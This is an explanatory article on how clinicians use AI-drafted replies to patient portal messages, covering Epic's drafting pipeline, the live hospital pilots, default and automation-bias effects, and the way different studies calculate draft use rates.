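# How Clinicians Use AI-Drafted Replies to Patient Portal Messages

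## Portal messages and how the drafts are made

AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages are answers that a language model writes to questions patients send their care teams online. A clinician sees each draft before anything is sent to the patient and can edit or ignore it. Hospitals in the United States began trying these drafts in 2023, mostly in software from Epic Systems, the country's largest vendor of electronic health records, and a Dutch university hospital followed in 2024. The hospitals wanted to relieve staff whose inboxes were overfull. But replies often contain medical advice, so the drafts also raise the question of whether clinicians who start from one still decide what to advise or mostly approve what the model proposed.

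### Portals, inboxes and who answers

A patient portal is a secure website where patients can see part of their health record. Hu, Guo and colleagues report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (2025) that nearly 90% of US health systems have one. Patients use portals to ask questions between visits, request refills and follow up on laboratory results. Their messages go to the in-basket, an inbox inside the health record.

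Nurses and other staff who are not doctors often answer patients' messages. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 physicians, nurses, clinical pharmacists and advanced practice staff (such as nurse practitioners) at Stanford Health Care in California for five weeks. In gastroenterology and hepatology, ten nurses averaged about 247 replies each, while 58 physicians and advanced practice staff averaged about 19, so the nurses wrote roughly two thirds of the division's replies. In primary care, by contrast, physicians and advanced practice staff averaged 102 replies each and wrote about nine in ten of the replies there.

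In some clinics, medical assistants also answer portal messages. English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot at UCHealth in Colorado, described in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*. They suspect that the harder messages tend to reach physicians and that assistants may regard anything clinical as outside their role. If so, the tool drafts replies to different kinds of questions depending on whose inbox it serves.

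Hospitals took an interest in AI-drafted replies because of the volume of portal messages. Garcia and colleagues cite a 157% increase in portal messaging during the COVID-19 pandemic compared with the period before it. A study that Jane Long and colleagues published in JAMA in June 2026, using Epic records from 2,067 hospitals and 47,100 clinics, found continued growth. Patients' messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to NYU Langone, the New York health system where the team works. The two percentages can't be multiplied together because the second period starts in the pandemic's first year and so overlaps with the first.

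Healthcare Dive gives the JAMA figures as 0.99 messages per patient in 2020 and 2.5 in 2025. NYU Langone's announcement gives 2.2 and 5.4, which must use a different denominator. Over the same years, office visits rose 17% and telephone calls fell by about 6%, so the messages largely added to existing work. Messages from clinicians and other staff grew much more slowly, by 24%.

### From message to draft

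Stanford and the University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands ran the same Epic tool about eight months apart, and together they have described fairly fully how a draft is made. The Dutch account is *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025).

In an invented example, a 61-year-old man who started a new blood pressure tablet two weeks ago writes through the portal that he feels dizzy when he gets up in the morning. He asks whether he should stop the tablet or whether this can wait for his appointment in three weeks.

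**Eligibility.** Stanford excluded messages from drafting if they were not in English, had an attachment, or came from a proxy (someone who writes on the patient's behalf). The man's message qualifies, but the clinician would have found no draft if his daughter had written it for him or if he had attached a photograph of his home readings. Stanford's clinicians answered 12,844 messages during the pilot, and 9,621 of them (75%) had a draft. The exclusion rules accounted for 2,596 of the messages without a draft (20% of the total), and technical limits, such as too little computing capacity, accounted for the other 627 (5%).

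The Groningen team ran the tool in Dutch, and the language caused less trouble than they had expected. Early drafts contained mistakes such as "no ears" for hearing loss, which the team corrected while still writing the instructions.

**Sorting.** GPT-3.5 Turbo, a small OpenAI model that Epic chose to save money and computing power, sorts the message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. The dizzy man's message would presumably go to medications. The description of Groningen's process is unclear, because Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues write both that the model classified messages by their content and that the patient picked a category before sending. Who does the sorting matters because the reply to a message in the wrong category is drafted with instructions written for another kind of question.

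Each category has its own prompt, the written instructions that the model receives along with the message. The software adds information from the chart. At Stanford this included the patient's name, age, department, allergies and last clinic note. At Groningen it included name, age, allergies, medication list and future appointments, and Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues don't mention a clinic note. All 14 Groningen specialties shared one set of prompts, which the clinicians could not see.

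A draft can take into account only the patient information in the prompt. For the dizzy man, it could account for a second drug that lowers blood pressure only if the prompt included his medication list or he mentioned the drug himself. The Colorado team saw this effect when it added the assessment and plan, the part of a visit note where the clinician records conclusions and next steps. When one patient wrote that her hot flashes had subsided, the draft encouraged her to keep up her plant-based diet, which she had not mentioned but her last note had recommended.

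GPT-4, OpenAI's larger model, then writes the reply. Its temperature setting controls how much chance enters its choice of words. Groningen used a temperature of 0, at which the same message should produce nearly the same draft every time. UW Health in Wisconsin used 1, at which repeated runs can give noticeably different drafts. Epic had fixed that temperature and capped the length at 500 tokens, or a few hundred words, and the hospital could change neither, according to *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024).

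A draft takes about a minute to produce. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), a study of the tool at UC San Diego Health, cites Epic's average of 55 seconds for one day in January 2024. If no draft was ready within four minutes, the physician got the message without one.

When a clinician opens a message, the draft appears with it, next to two buttons. "Start with draft" opens a reply containing the model's text, and "start blank reply" opens an empty one. Stanford's clinicians could also use the ordinary reply button. At Groningen, clinicians could not send a draft directly from this screen and had to open it as a reply and review it first. At San Diego, the draft button also added the physician's sign-off, and by default the message included a notice that software had generated part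 of it and that the named physician had reviewed and edited it. Wisconsin told patients in general terms that AI might help draft replies, but did not label individual messages.

A draft can be generated whether or not anyone answers the patient's message. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that the tool at NYU Langone drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response.

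### What a short reply decides

Suppose the draft for the dizzy man reads: "I'm sorry to hear you have been feeling dizzy. This is common in the first weeks on a new blood pressure medicine. Please keep taking it, stand up slowly and drink plenty of water. We will check your blood pressure at your appointment."

That pleasant reply of about 40 words contains three medical decisions. The first, about urgency (which clinicians call acuity), is that the dizziness can wait three weeks. The second is that the patient should stay on the tablet. The third is that the clinician will do nothing until the visit, so there will be no phone call, blood test or lower dose. Only the instruction to keep taking the tablet looks like a decision. The judgement about urgency is implied by the words "at your appointment", and a busy reader could easily miss it. The draft also contains no question about whether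 he has fainted or fallen, and a yes could change all three decisions.

Drafts from the pilots contain decisions of the same sort:

- **Urgency.** A Colorado patient reported a thin yellowish trickle from one nostril and asked whether to do anything before an annual visit that was already in the calendar. The draft raised a possible leak of the fluid around the brain and advised an appointment as soon as possible. English and colleagues thought this might suit a neurosurgery clinic but was not relevant in the clinic that received it. The tool had no information about the clinic's specialty.
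- **What the patient should do.** A Groningen patient had a question about sending in a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The draft suggested waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician's reply made it four, and added that a high result might lead to further cultures.
- **What the clinician will do.** A San Diego patient who was losing weight on a prescription drug wrote that the pharmacy had the 1.75 mg dose. The draft offered to write a new prescription for it, while recommending an appointment to discuss the change. The physician dropped the offer, raised a worry about the strength and the side effects, and asked what the patient thought.

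In each case the clinician, or the team that reviewed the draft, reached a different answer from the model's, so these examples show where decisions arise but not how often the drafts got them wrong. Many messages involve no medical decision. One Colorado patient wanted an address for a holiday gift basket, and the draft politely declined the gift. The US agency that runs Medicare makes a similar distinction, with billing codes for portal messages that involve medical decision-making and take more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days, as Guo, Hu and colleagues note in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026).

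### The live pilots

Guo and colleagues found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. Most of them used simulated messages or old ones with the names removed, which can test the quality of a draft but cannot show what a clinician does with one on a working day. The main published pilots in live clinics are these:

| Site | Dates | Clinicians with drafts | Model | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
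| UW Health, Wisconsin | 30 Apr–12 Dec 2023, then to 10 Feb 2024 | 27 physicians; 17 nurses joined for the last phase | GPT-4 | Afshar and colleagues |
| UC San Diego Health | Summer 2023 | 52 physicians | GPT-4 | Tai-Seale and colleagues |
| Stanford Health Care | 10 Jul–13 Aug 2023 | 162 physicians, advanced practice staff, nurses and pharmacists | GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort, GPT-4 to draft | Garcia and colleagues |
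| UCHealth, Colorado | Sep 2023–Mar 2024 | 166 users in 9 clinics | GPT-4 | English and colleagues |
| NYU Langone, New York | Oct 2023–Aug 2024 | 75 health professionals | Probably GPT-4 | *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses* |
| UMC Groningen | 1 Mar–19 Jun 2024 | 100 clinicians in 14 specialties | GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort, GPT-4 to draft | Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues |

Two entries in the model column are second-hand. The San Diego entry comes from the review by Hu and colleagues. For New York, NYU Stern reports that NYU Langone licensed a private copy of GPT-4 in 2023 and used it to draft replies for another study, so the pilot probably used GPT-4 too. Colorado's total of 166 users is a little uncertain, since the paper's breakdown of nurses, assistants and clinicians adds up to 119. Hu and colleagues list one more live pilot, by Yan and colleagues (2024), in which 69 primary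 care clinicians received GPT-4 drafts.

The sites chose their clinicians in different ways, which affects how comparable they are. Stanford enrolled two whole divisions and let people opt out. San Diego asked for volunteers; 43% of the physicians signed up, and the 70 who did not served as a comparison group. Groningen gave the tool to clinicians who completed a mandatory online course. People who volunteer or take a course are probably more enthusiastic about the drafts than their colleagues, so Stanford's group should come closest to what happens when a hospital simply turns the tool on.

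### The tool in 2026

It is harder to establish which model writes Epic's drafts now. The most recent evidence is from 2026. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's drafts for 51 messages from radiation oncology patients with replies from two systems the hospital managed itself, one using GPT-4.1 and the other Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The abstract names those two models but identifies Epic's drafts only by vendor.

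Six clinicians rated the overall quality of the replies out of five without knowing which system had written each one. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95, the GPT-4.1 system's 4.27 and the Gemini system's 4.39. The clinicians also expected Epic's drafts to need more editing. Cao and colleagues used a small set of selected messages from one specialty and did not measure actual editing time. The difference in ratings may not be due to the model alone, because a system that a hospital builds for one specialty can also have better instructions and more relevant chart data.

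The pilots in the table used GPT-4 with prompts from 2023 and 2024, so a hospital that turns the tool on in 2026 may get different drafts. The ratings from Cao and colleagues give little reason to assume those drafts will be much better.

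## How a draft could become the decision

Clinicians who edit a draft may still leave its medical decisions unchanged, because people often keep an answer they are given, even when they are free to change it. Researchers have studied this behaviour as default effects, anchoring and automation bias.

### Default, anchoring and automation bias

Suppose that a clinician opens the draft for the dizzy man at the end of a long day, with a full inbox behind it.

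A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing to change it. Once she has opened the draft as her reply, the sentence "We will check your blood pressure at your appointment" becomes the default. If she leaves it in, the man waits three weeks. To arrange a phone call for the next morning instead, she has to think of it, delete the sentence and type another.

People keep defaults partly to save effort. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing* found that prescribers needed far fewer keystrokes to follow national recommendations after clinics changed the preset on an opioid prescribing screen to match them. People also take a default as advice. In *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, many interviewees thought the preset number indicated what was expected and appropriate. One resident said, "We're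 very hardwired to believe Epic," referring to the health record software that also supplies the drafts.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one sees. An anchored clinician thinks about the reply, but she starts from the draft's answer and changes it too little. If the draft suggests an appointment in three weeks, she may shorten the wait to two, when the patient's message alone would have led her to offer an appointment the next day. Her edit looks like independent judgement, although the draft largely determined the answer.

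Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with less checking than it needs. It would affect what she does before she edits anything. The draft reads as though someone had already looked at the man's chart, so she does not open his medication list. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. She would make this error if she told the man to keep taking the tablet when his chart gives a reason to stop. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. For example, she never asks whether he has fainted because the draft doesn't include that question. The missing question is probably harder to catch than the wrong advice, since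 nothing on the screen is wrong.

The evidence for automation bias in medicine is fairly strong, though little of it concerns written text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Other studies found smaller effects. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong computer readings of heart tracings in about a quarter of cases. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites another in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a system's wrong one in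 6% of cases.

A fluent draft might make the bias worse, because confident prose can suggest more certainty than the model's output deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern that the studies it covers did not test directly. A related mechanism has better support. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a system more as its output gets harder to verify. Checking a draft's grammar takes seconds, but checking whether the man can safely wait three weeks means opening his chart and perhaps phoning him. Tiredness would plausibly strengthen all of these effects, since it makes typing, reconsidering and looking things up feel like more work.

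### Default effects in prescribing

The clearest data on defaults in medicine come from prescribing, because the health record stores what the physician ordered and a hospital can change the default quickly.

In January 2012 the University of Pennsylvania changed the drug search for internal medicine physicians at two clinics. The search had listed brand-name and generic drugs together, but after the change it showed only generics unless the physician clicked through to the brands. Family medicine physicians at two other clinics kept the old search. *Using default options within the electronic health record* (2014) found that generic prescribing rose 5.4 percentage points more among the internists (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 8.7). The gain was 10.5 points for beta-blockers, a group of heart and blood pressure drugs, with no clear change for drugs that reduce stomach acid.

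The university's health system then tried a stronger version in all specialties. From November 2014 the prescription screen had a checkbox labelled "dispense as written", and any physician who left it empty ordered the generic. Generic prescribing rose from 75.3% to 98.4%, according to Healio's *Changing default options in EHR increases generic prescribing rates* (2016). The checkbox probably had more effect than the list, from which physicians still had to pick a drug, because a physician who chose a brand name out of habit now prescribed the generic unless she ticked the box. Mitesh Patel, who led the study, and his colleagues acknowledged that some of the increase may have made no difference to patients, because pharmacies often replace brands with generics anyway.

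The exception in those results was Synthroid, a brand of thyroid hormone whose hormone levels differ from those of its generic version. Penn Medicine reported that physicians overrode the default for Synthroid 22% of the time, compared with about 2% for most drugs. So physicians who left the box empty for most drugs had not stopped deciding altogether, since they overrode the default when they had a reason to.

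Defaults for opioid quantities had weaker effects. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial across 36 primary care and emergency sites at Montefiore Medical Center in New York. At half the sites, Epic's software filled in 10 tablets on every new opioid prescription. The other sites kept their old settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank field. Among 21,331 patients, the new default raised the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points and cut the average prescription by 2.1 tablets. Nearly half the prescriptions at the sites with the new default were still for more than 10 tablets, so prescribers were willing to change the number.

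A default can also suit some patients worse than others. In an exploratory analysis by Bachhuber and colleagues, the 10-tablet default raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 percentage points more among patients on stronger opioids than among those on weaker ones, and emergency visits by 1.7 points more. The researchers suggest that some patients on stronger opioids may have come back because their pain was undertreated.

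Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues tested how the preset number of opioid tablets in an electronic health record affects prescriptions. At two emergency departments in California, they switched the preset at random every four weeks between 5, 10, 15 and a blank field, without telling the staff. Across 4,320 prescriptions, each extra tablet in the preset was associated with 0.19 extra tablets prescribed, or 0.08 after adjustment, as HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) reported. Raising the preset by ten tablets therefore added only one or two to the average prescription. In 15 comparisons between pairs of presets, the lower one led to fewer tablets in eight, made no difference in six and led to more in one, according to HealthDay (2020).

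One hospital made a platelet count a preset order after blood transfusions, and the share of patients for whom staff ordered the test rose from 7% to 59.4%. To test whether the default had caused the rise, the hospital switched it off, and the share fell to 7.5%. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review that includes this case, reports that all nine changes of default it covers moved practice in the intended direction. The review rated three of the studies at serious risk of bias.

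Defaults had their largest effects where physicians had no strong view and overriding took an extra step. This suggests that clinicians are most likely to accept the parts of a draft they have no firm opinion about. The clinician answering the dizzy man may well have a firm opinion about his tablet, and she would probably correct a draft that got it wrong. But she may not have an opinion about whether three weeks is soon enough, and if so, she is likely to leave the draft's wording as it is.

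The comparison is limited because in these studies a hospital chose the preset deliberately, to cut costs or bring prescribing closer to guidelines, while nobody chooses the advice in a particular draft before the clinician sees it.

### A cutoff for sepsis alerts

A default cutoff is a preset threshold that turns a prediction score into an action, such as an alert, unless someone changes it. The best-known example in hospitals is the cutoff in Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The software scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes the hospital's cutoff. Below the cutoff, staff have to notice any sepsis without an alert.

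*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the cutoff the hospital had chosen from the range Epic suggested, the model flagged 18% of all patients and missed 67% of those with sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Only about one alert in eight was right.

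Epic replied that Michigan had set the cutoff low, which would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Lowering any cutoff has that effect, but a higher one would have missed even more of the patients with sepsis. The company and the hospital were arguing about the number that determined which patients staff were alerted to.

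No single cutoff would have suited every hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version over 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The cutoff needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, even though each system had tuned the model on its own patients. If Michigan used Emory's cutoff, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and staff would have no obvious way of knowing.

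The sepsis studies show that a cutoff controls who gets flagged, but they provide much less evidence about what clinicians then did. The usual worry with alerts is that clinicians will ignore them, which is the opposite of automation bias. At a cutoff of 25, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* counted roughly 24 false alerts for every true one when it evaluated each score separately, and clinicians may stop paying attention at that rate. A draft reply, unlike an alert, does part of the clinician's work, so she has a reason to keep it even if she doubts it.

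### The draft and the prompt

The opening screen makes the clinician choose between the draft and a blank reply, and if she does nothing, the patient gets no answer, so the draft is not strictly a default. Hospitals have used such forced choices to weaken defaults. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) report in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* that one emergency department removed the preset quantity for its most prescribed opioid, and prescribing fell over the next four months.

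But the forced choice comes too early to protect the medical decisions. An emergency physician with an empty quantity field has to decide on a quantity, while a clinician who clicks "start with draft" has only decided where to begin writing. She has not yet considered the three medical decisions in the reply to the dizzy man, and the draft already contains an answer to each. Each sentence in the draft acts as a small default because it stays unless she changes it.

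Drafts also differ from cutoffs because the model writes a new draft for each message, while a cutoff is one number applied to everyone. A hospital can calculate how many of last year's patients a cutoff of 14 would have flagged, but someone would have to read the drafts to count how many advised waiting. A badly set cutoff also affects every patient who gets a score, while a bad sentence in one draft affects one patient.

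The prompt is the closer parallel to the cutoff, because the hospital or vendor writes it once and the model follows it for every message. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues explain that the Groningen team fixed its prompts when the tool went live and that an agreement with Epic bars their publication. Dermatologists and kidney specialists there worked with the same prompts, and researchers elsewhere cannot check how those prompts shaped the drafts. The four health systems in the sepsis study needed four different cutoffs to get the same result, which gives some reason to doubt that the same prompts suit 14 specialties. The specialties at Groningen did differ widely in how much they used the drafts, though differences in their patients' questions may also explain that.

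To comply with European rules on medical devices, the Groningen team's prompts told the model not to give medical advice. If the draft for the dizzy man never mentions lowering his dose, a clinician who doesn't know about this instruction might think that nothing in his chart pointed to a lower dose, when the instruction may have ruled the subject out. The instruction also didn't always work, since the draft about the norovirus sample still told the patient when to send it in.

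That looseness makes a prompt harder to manage than a cutoff. Nobody can calculate the effect of rewording an instruction, so a team has to generate drafts and read them. The Groningen team did this carefully by the standards of these pilots. It tested each version on at least 20 old messages per category over three to six rounds, and six physicians then tried the result for three months in a practice version of the record. Clinicians judged whether the drafts were correct, harmful or useful. Reviewers could still miss a tilt towards "wait for your appointment", because the advice is acceptable in most single messages and the pattern only shows up across hundreds.

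### Four signs that the draft decided

If drafts were settling medical decisions, researchers should find that clinicians send them nearly unedited and that the medical content of their replies differs from what they would have written unaided. Clinicians would also agree more with one another, and errors in the drafts would remain in the replies patients receive. Each of these could also happen when clinicians still make the decisions themselves.

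Light editing may mean that the draft was right, as with a polite answer about a gift basket. Penn's physicians accepted the generic about 98% of the time, mostly for good reason, and the Synthroid figure shows that they could still object. It is therefore more useful to ask whether clinicians edit bad drafts more than good ones. Heavy editing doesn't prove that a clinician made the decision independently of the draft, either. She can rewrite the greeting and tone but keep the three-week wait, or change one word to move a stool test from three weeks to four. Text overlap, a score for how many words the draft and the sent reply share, would rate the first as a big change and the second as almost none.

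A shift in medical content is harder to detect, because a working clinic's records don't show what the clinician would have written without the draft. Comparing replies that began from drafts with replies that began blank doesn't solve this, because clinicians presumably use the draft more often when it already matches their plan. Experiments can get closer. Those at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and at MedStar Health had physicians edit drafts for this sort of comparison. Even a clear shift may be harmless or helpful, for example if the draft reminded a tired clinician of a question she would have forgotten.

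Some evidence also suggests that clinicians can read a model's assessment without shifting their own judgement towards it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is reassuring but only partly relevant, because those physicians were holding consultations and writing up their own findings. A clinician answering a portal message has less information of her own to check the model's text against, and she may send that text as her answer.

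A shared default should make clinicians agree more. Delgado and colleagues found in *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities* (2018) that when two emergency departments replaced a blank quantity field with a preset of 10 tablets, the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 rose from 20.6% to 43.3%. Agreement can be an improvement. After one health system made 90 days the standard length for prescriptions of statins, which lower cholesterol, the share of 90-day prescriptions rose from 70.7% to 91.7%, and the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic White patients shrank from 19.9 percentage points to 6.9, according to *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*. Clinicians who converge on a draft may also be converging on the right answer. Agreement becomes a problem when patients need different answers,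 as the Montefiore patients on stronger opioids perhaps did. It is also hard to measure in a live clinic, where a message normally gets one reply, so researchers have to give the same message to several clinicians.

Errors that remain after editing affect patients most directly, but they also need a comparison, because clinicians make mistakes when writing from scratch too. A clinician might have made the same mistake unaided if the chart lacked the relevant fact. What counts as an error can also depend on the clinic, as with the Colorado draft's warning about a runny nose. A clinician who leaves a weak sentence in the reply may already have phoned the patient. The strongest evidence against the drafts would be an error that clinicians often miss when editing but seldom make when writing unaided.

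Researchers also have to look specifically for omissions. A reviewer who marks only false statements might find none in the draft reply to the dizzy man and would overlook the missing question about fainting.

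## How often clinicians started from the draft

To answer a message, a clinician first has to click a button, and the audit log (the health record system's automatic record of each click and its time) stores which one. Researchers can therefore count how often clinicians started from the draft without relying on anyone's memory. The use rate is the share of replies with an available draft that the clinician began from that draft. Researchers reported use rates between 11% and 20% in most of the American pilots. But the hospitals did not all use the same denominator, so part of the difference between their rates comes from the calculation rather than from what clinicians did.

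### One set of clicks, three percentages

Garcia and colleagues ran the five-week Stanford pilot without a comparison group. Preparation consisted only of an email and some brief presentations at group meetings. The hospital enrolled 197 people, and the researchers left out 35: 14 who had tried the tool before the launch, 16 who were away, and five nurses who did not work in a particular clinic.

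The log recorded a reply whenever a clinician clicked any of the three reply buttons. The Stanford team counted a draft as used if the clinician clicked "start with draft", regardless of what the clinician then did to the text. The team divided the number of drafts each clinician used by the number of that clinician's replies for which a draft was available, then averaged the clinicians' rates and got 20%.

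That method gives every clinician the same weight, regardless of how many messages they answer. Suppose one doctor answers a single message and starts from the draft, while a colleague answers 99 messages and never does. Their rates are 100% and 0%, which average 50%, although only one reply in 100 began from a draft.

The pattern at Stanford was similar but less extreme. The 162 clinicians used an average of 8.6 drafts each, or about 1,390 in total. That is 14.5% of the 9,621 replies for which a draft was available, and about 11% of all 12,844 replies. Garcia and colleagues report only the 20% figure; the two lower percentages are calculated from the averages and totals in their paper.

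The 20% is an average across clinicians, while the 14.5% is the share of replies that began from a draft among those that could have. The 11% is probably the most useful figure for patients, since it means that about one in nine of the replies these clinicians sent began as the model's text.

The same arithmetic, done group by group, changes the picture of who used the tool:

| Stanford group | Clinicians | Average of individual rates | Drafts used as a share of replies with a draft |
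|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians and advanced practice staff | 83 | 15.3% | 12.6% |
| Primary care nurses | 4 | 11.1% | 5.2% |
| Primary care pharmacists | 8 | 44.4% | 29.3% |
| Gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice staff | 58 | 24.0% | 8.5% |
| Gastroenterology nurses | 10 | 29.3% | 23.5% |
| All | 162 | 20.3% | 14.5% |

The last column comes from rounded averages, so its values could be off by about half a point. The gap between the two methods is widest for the gastroenterology physicians. Their average rate was 24%, but each of them used about one draft in five weeks, out of roughly 13 replies with a draft available. With so few replies per person, a doctor who tried the button once or twice could have a high rate.

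### Dividing by drafts instead of replies

English and colleagues calculated Colorado's rate as a share of all the drafts the tool produced. It wrote 21,323 drafts for the pilot's nine clinics, six of them in primary care, and staff used 2,596, or 12%. The total presumably includes drafts for messages that nobody answered through the portal. If staff had replied to only half of the messages, they would have started about 24% of their replies from a draft, which is above Stanford's rate by any of the three methods. English and colleagues do not report how many messages got a reply, so it is unclear from the 12% whether Colorado's staff were more or less inclined to use the drafts than Stanford's.

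The number of unanswered messages can greatly affect the use rate. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, the audit-log study from NYU Langone, reports an overall use rate of 19.4%. *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, an announcement from New York University's engineering school, NYU Tandon, describes this as a share of the cases in which the software showed a draft, and gives the number of messages as more than 55,000.

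The 19.4% of "cases" in which NYU Langone staff started from the draft are much more likely to be replies than messages. Staff answered only 20% of the messages that had drafts. If they had started from the draft for 19.4% of all those messages, nearly every reply would have begun from one, leaving almost no replies written from scratch for the study to compare with the drafted ones. The study did make that comparison, so staff probably used the draft for 19.4% of their replies, or about 4% of all messages with drafts. Out of every 100 drafts, about 80 were for messages that got no reply, 16 were for messages that staff answered without using the draft, and 4 were used to start a reply.

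*Poetic or Prosaic?*, a preprint about 30 primary care physicians at a large academic health system, covers September 2023 to August 2024. During that time the tool generated 66,200 drafts and showed the physicians 21,073, of which they used 2,264. They therefore used 11% of the drafts shown but only 3.4% of all drafts generated. Part of the gap is presumably due to a baseline period in which the system generated drafts without showing them to the physicians.

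Afshar and colleagues used another definition at UW Health in Wisconsin. They counted a draft as used if the physician saw it and sent it to the patient after final editing, so their measure depends on what was sent and not only on which button the physician clicked. The physicians used 1,327 of 7,605 drafts (17.5%). After nurses joined for the last phase, the two groups together used 920 of 2,573 drafts (35.8%).

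| Account | Period | Staff | Drafts used | Divided by | Use rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | Jul–Aug 2023 | 162 | About 1,390 (arithmetic) | Each clinician's replies with a draft, then averaged | 20% |
| Afshar and colleagues, physicians only | Apr–Dec 2023 | 27 | 1,327 | 7,605 drafts | 17.5% |
| Afshar and colleagues, with nurses | Dec 2023–Feb 2024 | 44 | 920 | 2,573 drafts | 35.8% |
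| English and colleagues | Sep 2023–Mar 2024 | 166 | 2,596 | 21,323 drafts | 12% |
| *Poetic or Prosaic?* | Sep 2023–Aug 2024 | 30 | 2,264 | 21,073 drafts shown | 11% |
| *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* | Oct 2023–Aug 2024 | 75 | Not given | Probably replies with a draft | 19.4% |

Two other pilots had much higher rates. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports an average of 38% for 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties. At Groningen, where everyone had taken a course before getting the tool, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that 58% of replies began from the draft. Differences in counting are unlikely to explain the whole gap between these rates and 20%. Training and self-selection may explain some of it, but nobody has compared the same tool with and without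 a course. Guo and colleagues, who reviewed the studies up to 2025, still describe adoption in live pilots as low.

### Roles and individuals

Stanford's eight primary care pharmacists had the highest average rate, 44%, compared with 15% for the physicians and advanced practice staff in the same division. A plausible reason is that pharmacists mostly answer questions about medicines, which vary less than the questions a family doctor gets and have their own prompt in the software. But the pharmacists sent few replies, so their 44% came to only about 40 drafts in the whole pilot. By contrast, the ten gastroenterology nurses made up 6% of the clinicians but accounted for about a third of all the drafts used.

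Stanford's four primary care nurses had the lowest average rate of any group, 11%, so it would be wrong to conclude that nurses like drafts more than doctors do. The differences between groups were statistically significant overall (p = .03), but one group had only four people and another had eight, so the ranking could easily change with a few more participants. Garcia and colleagues warn that their study may have been too small to identify subgroup differences.

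The jump at UW Health is hard to attribute to nurses, because the hospital added training at the same time and Afshar and colleagues give one combined rate for physicians and nurses. Unless the physicians also started using more drafts, the nurses must have used more than 35.8% of theirs, well above the 23.5% for Stanford's gastroenterology nurses. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that the training raised everyone's use. The kind of message also matters. Harder messages may go to physicians, so English and colleagues suggest that the software should take account of who will receive the draft.

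Differences between individuals were larger than differences between roles. The Stanford rates averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Since no rate can fall below zero, a spread that wide means that many clinicians used few or no drafts and at least some used them for more than half of their replies. Even among the ten gastroenterology nurses, who did similar work, the number of drafts used varied widely, with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 44.

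Reports of these figures sometimes confuse the share of occasions with the share of people. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes the NYU result as about a fifth of providers choosing the draft, but 19.4% is the share of occasions on which staff chose it. That figure could come from 75 staff who each used one draft in five, or from 15 who used every draft and 60 who used none.

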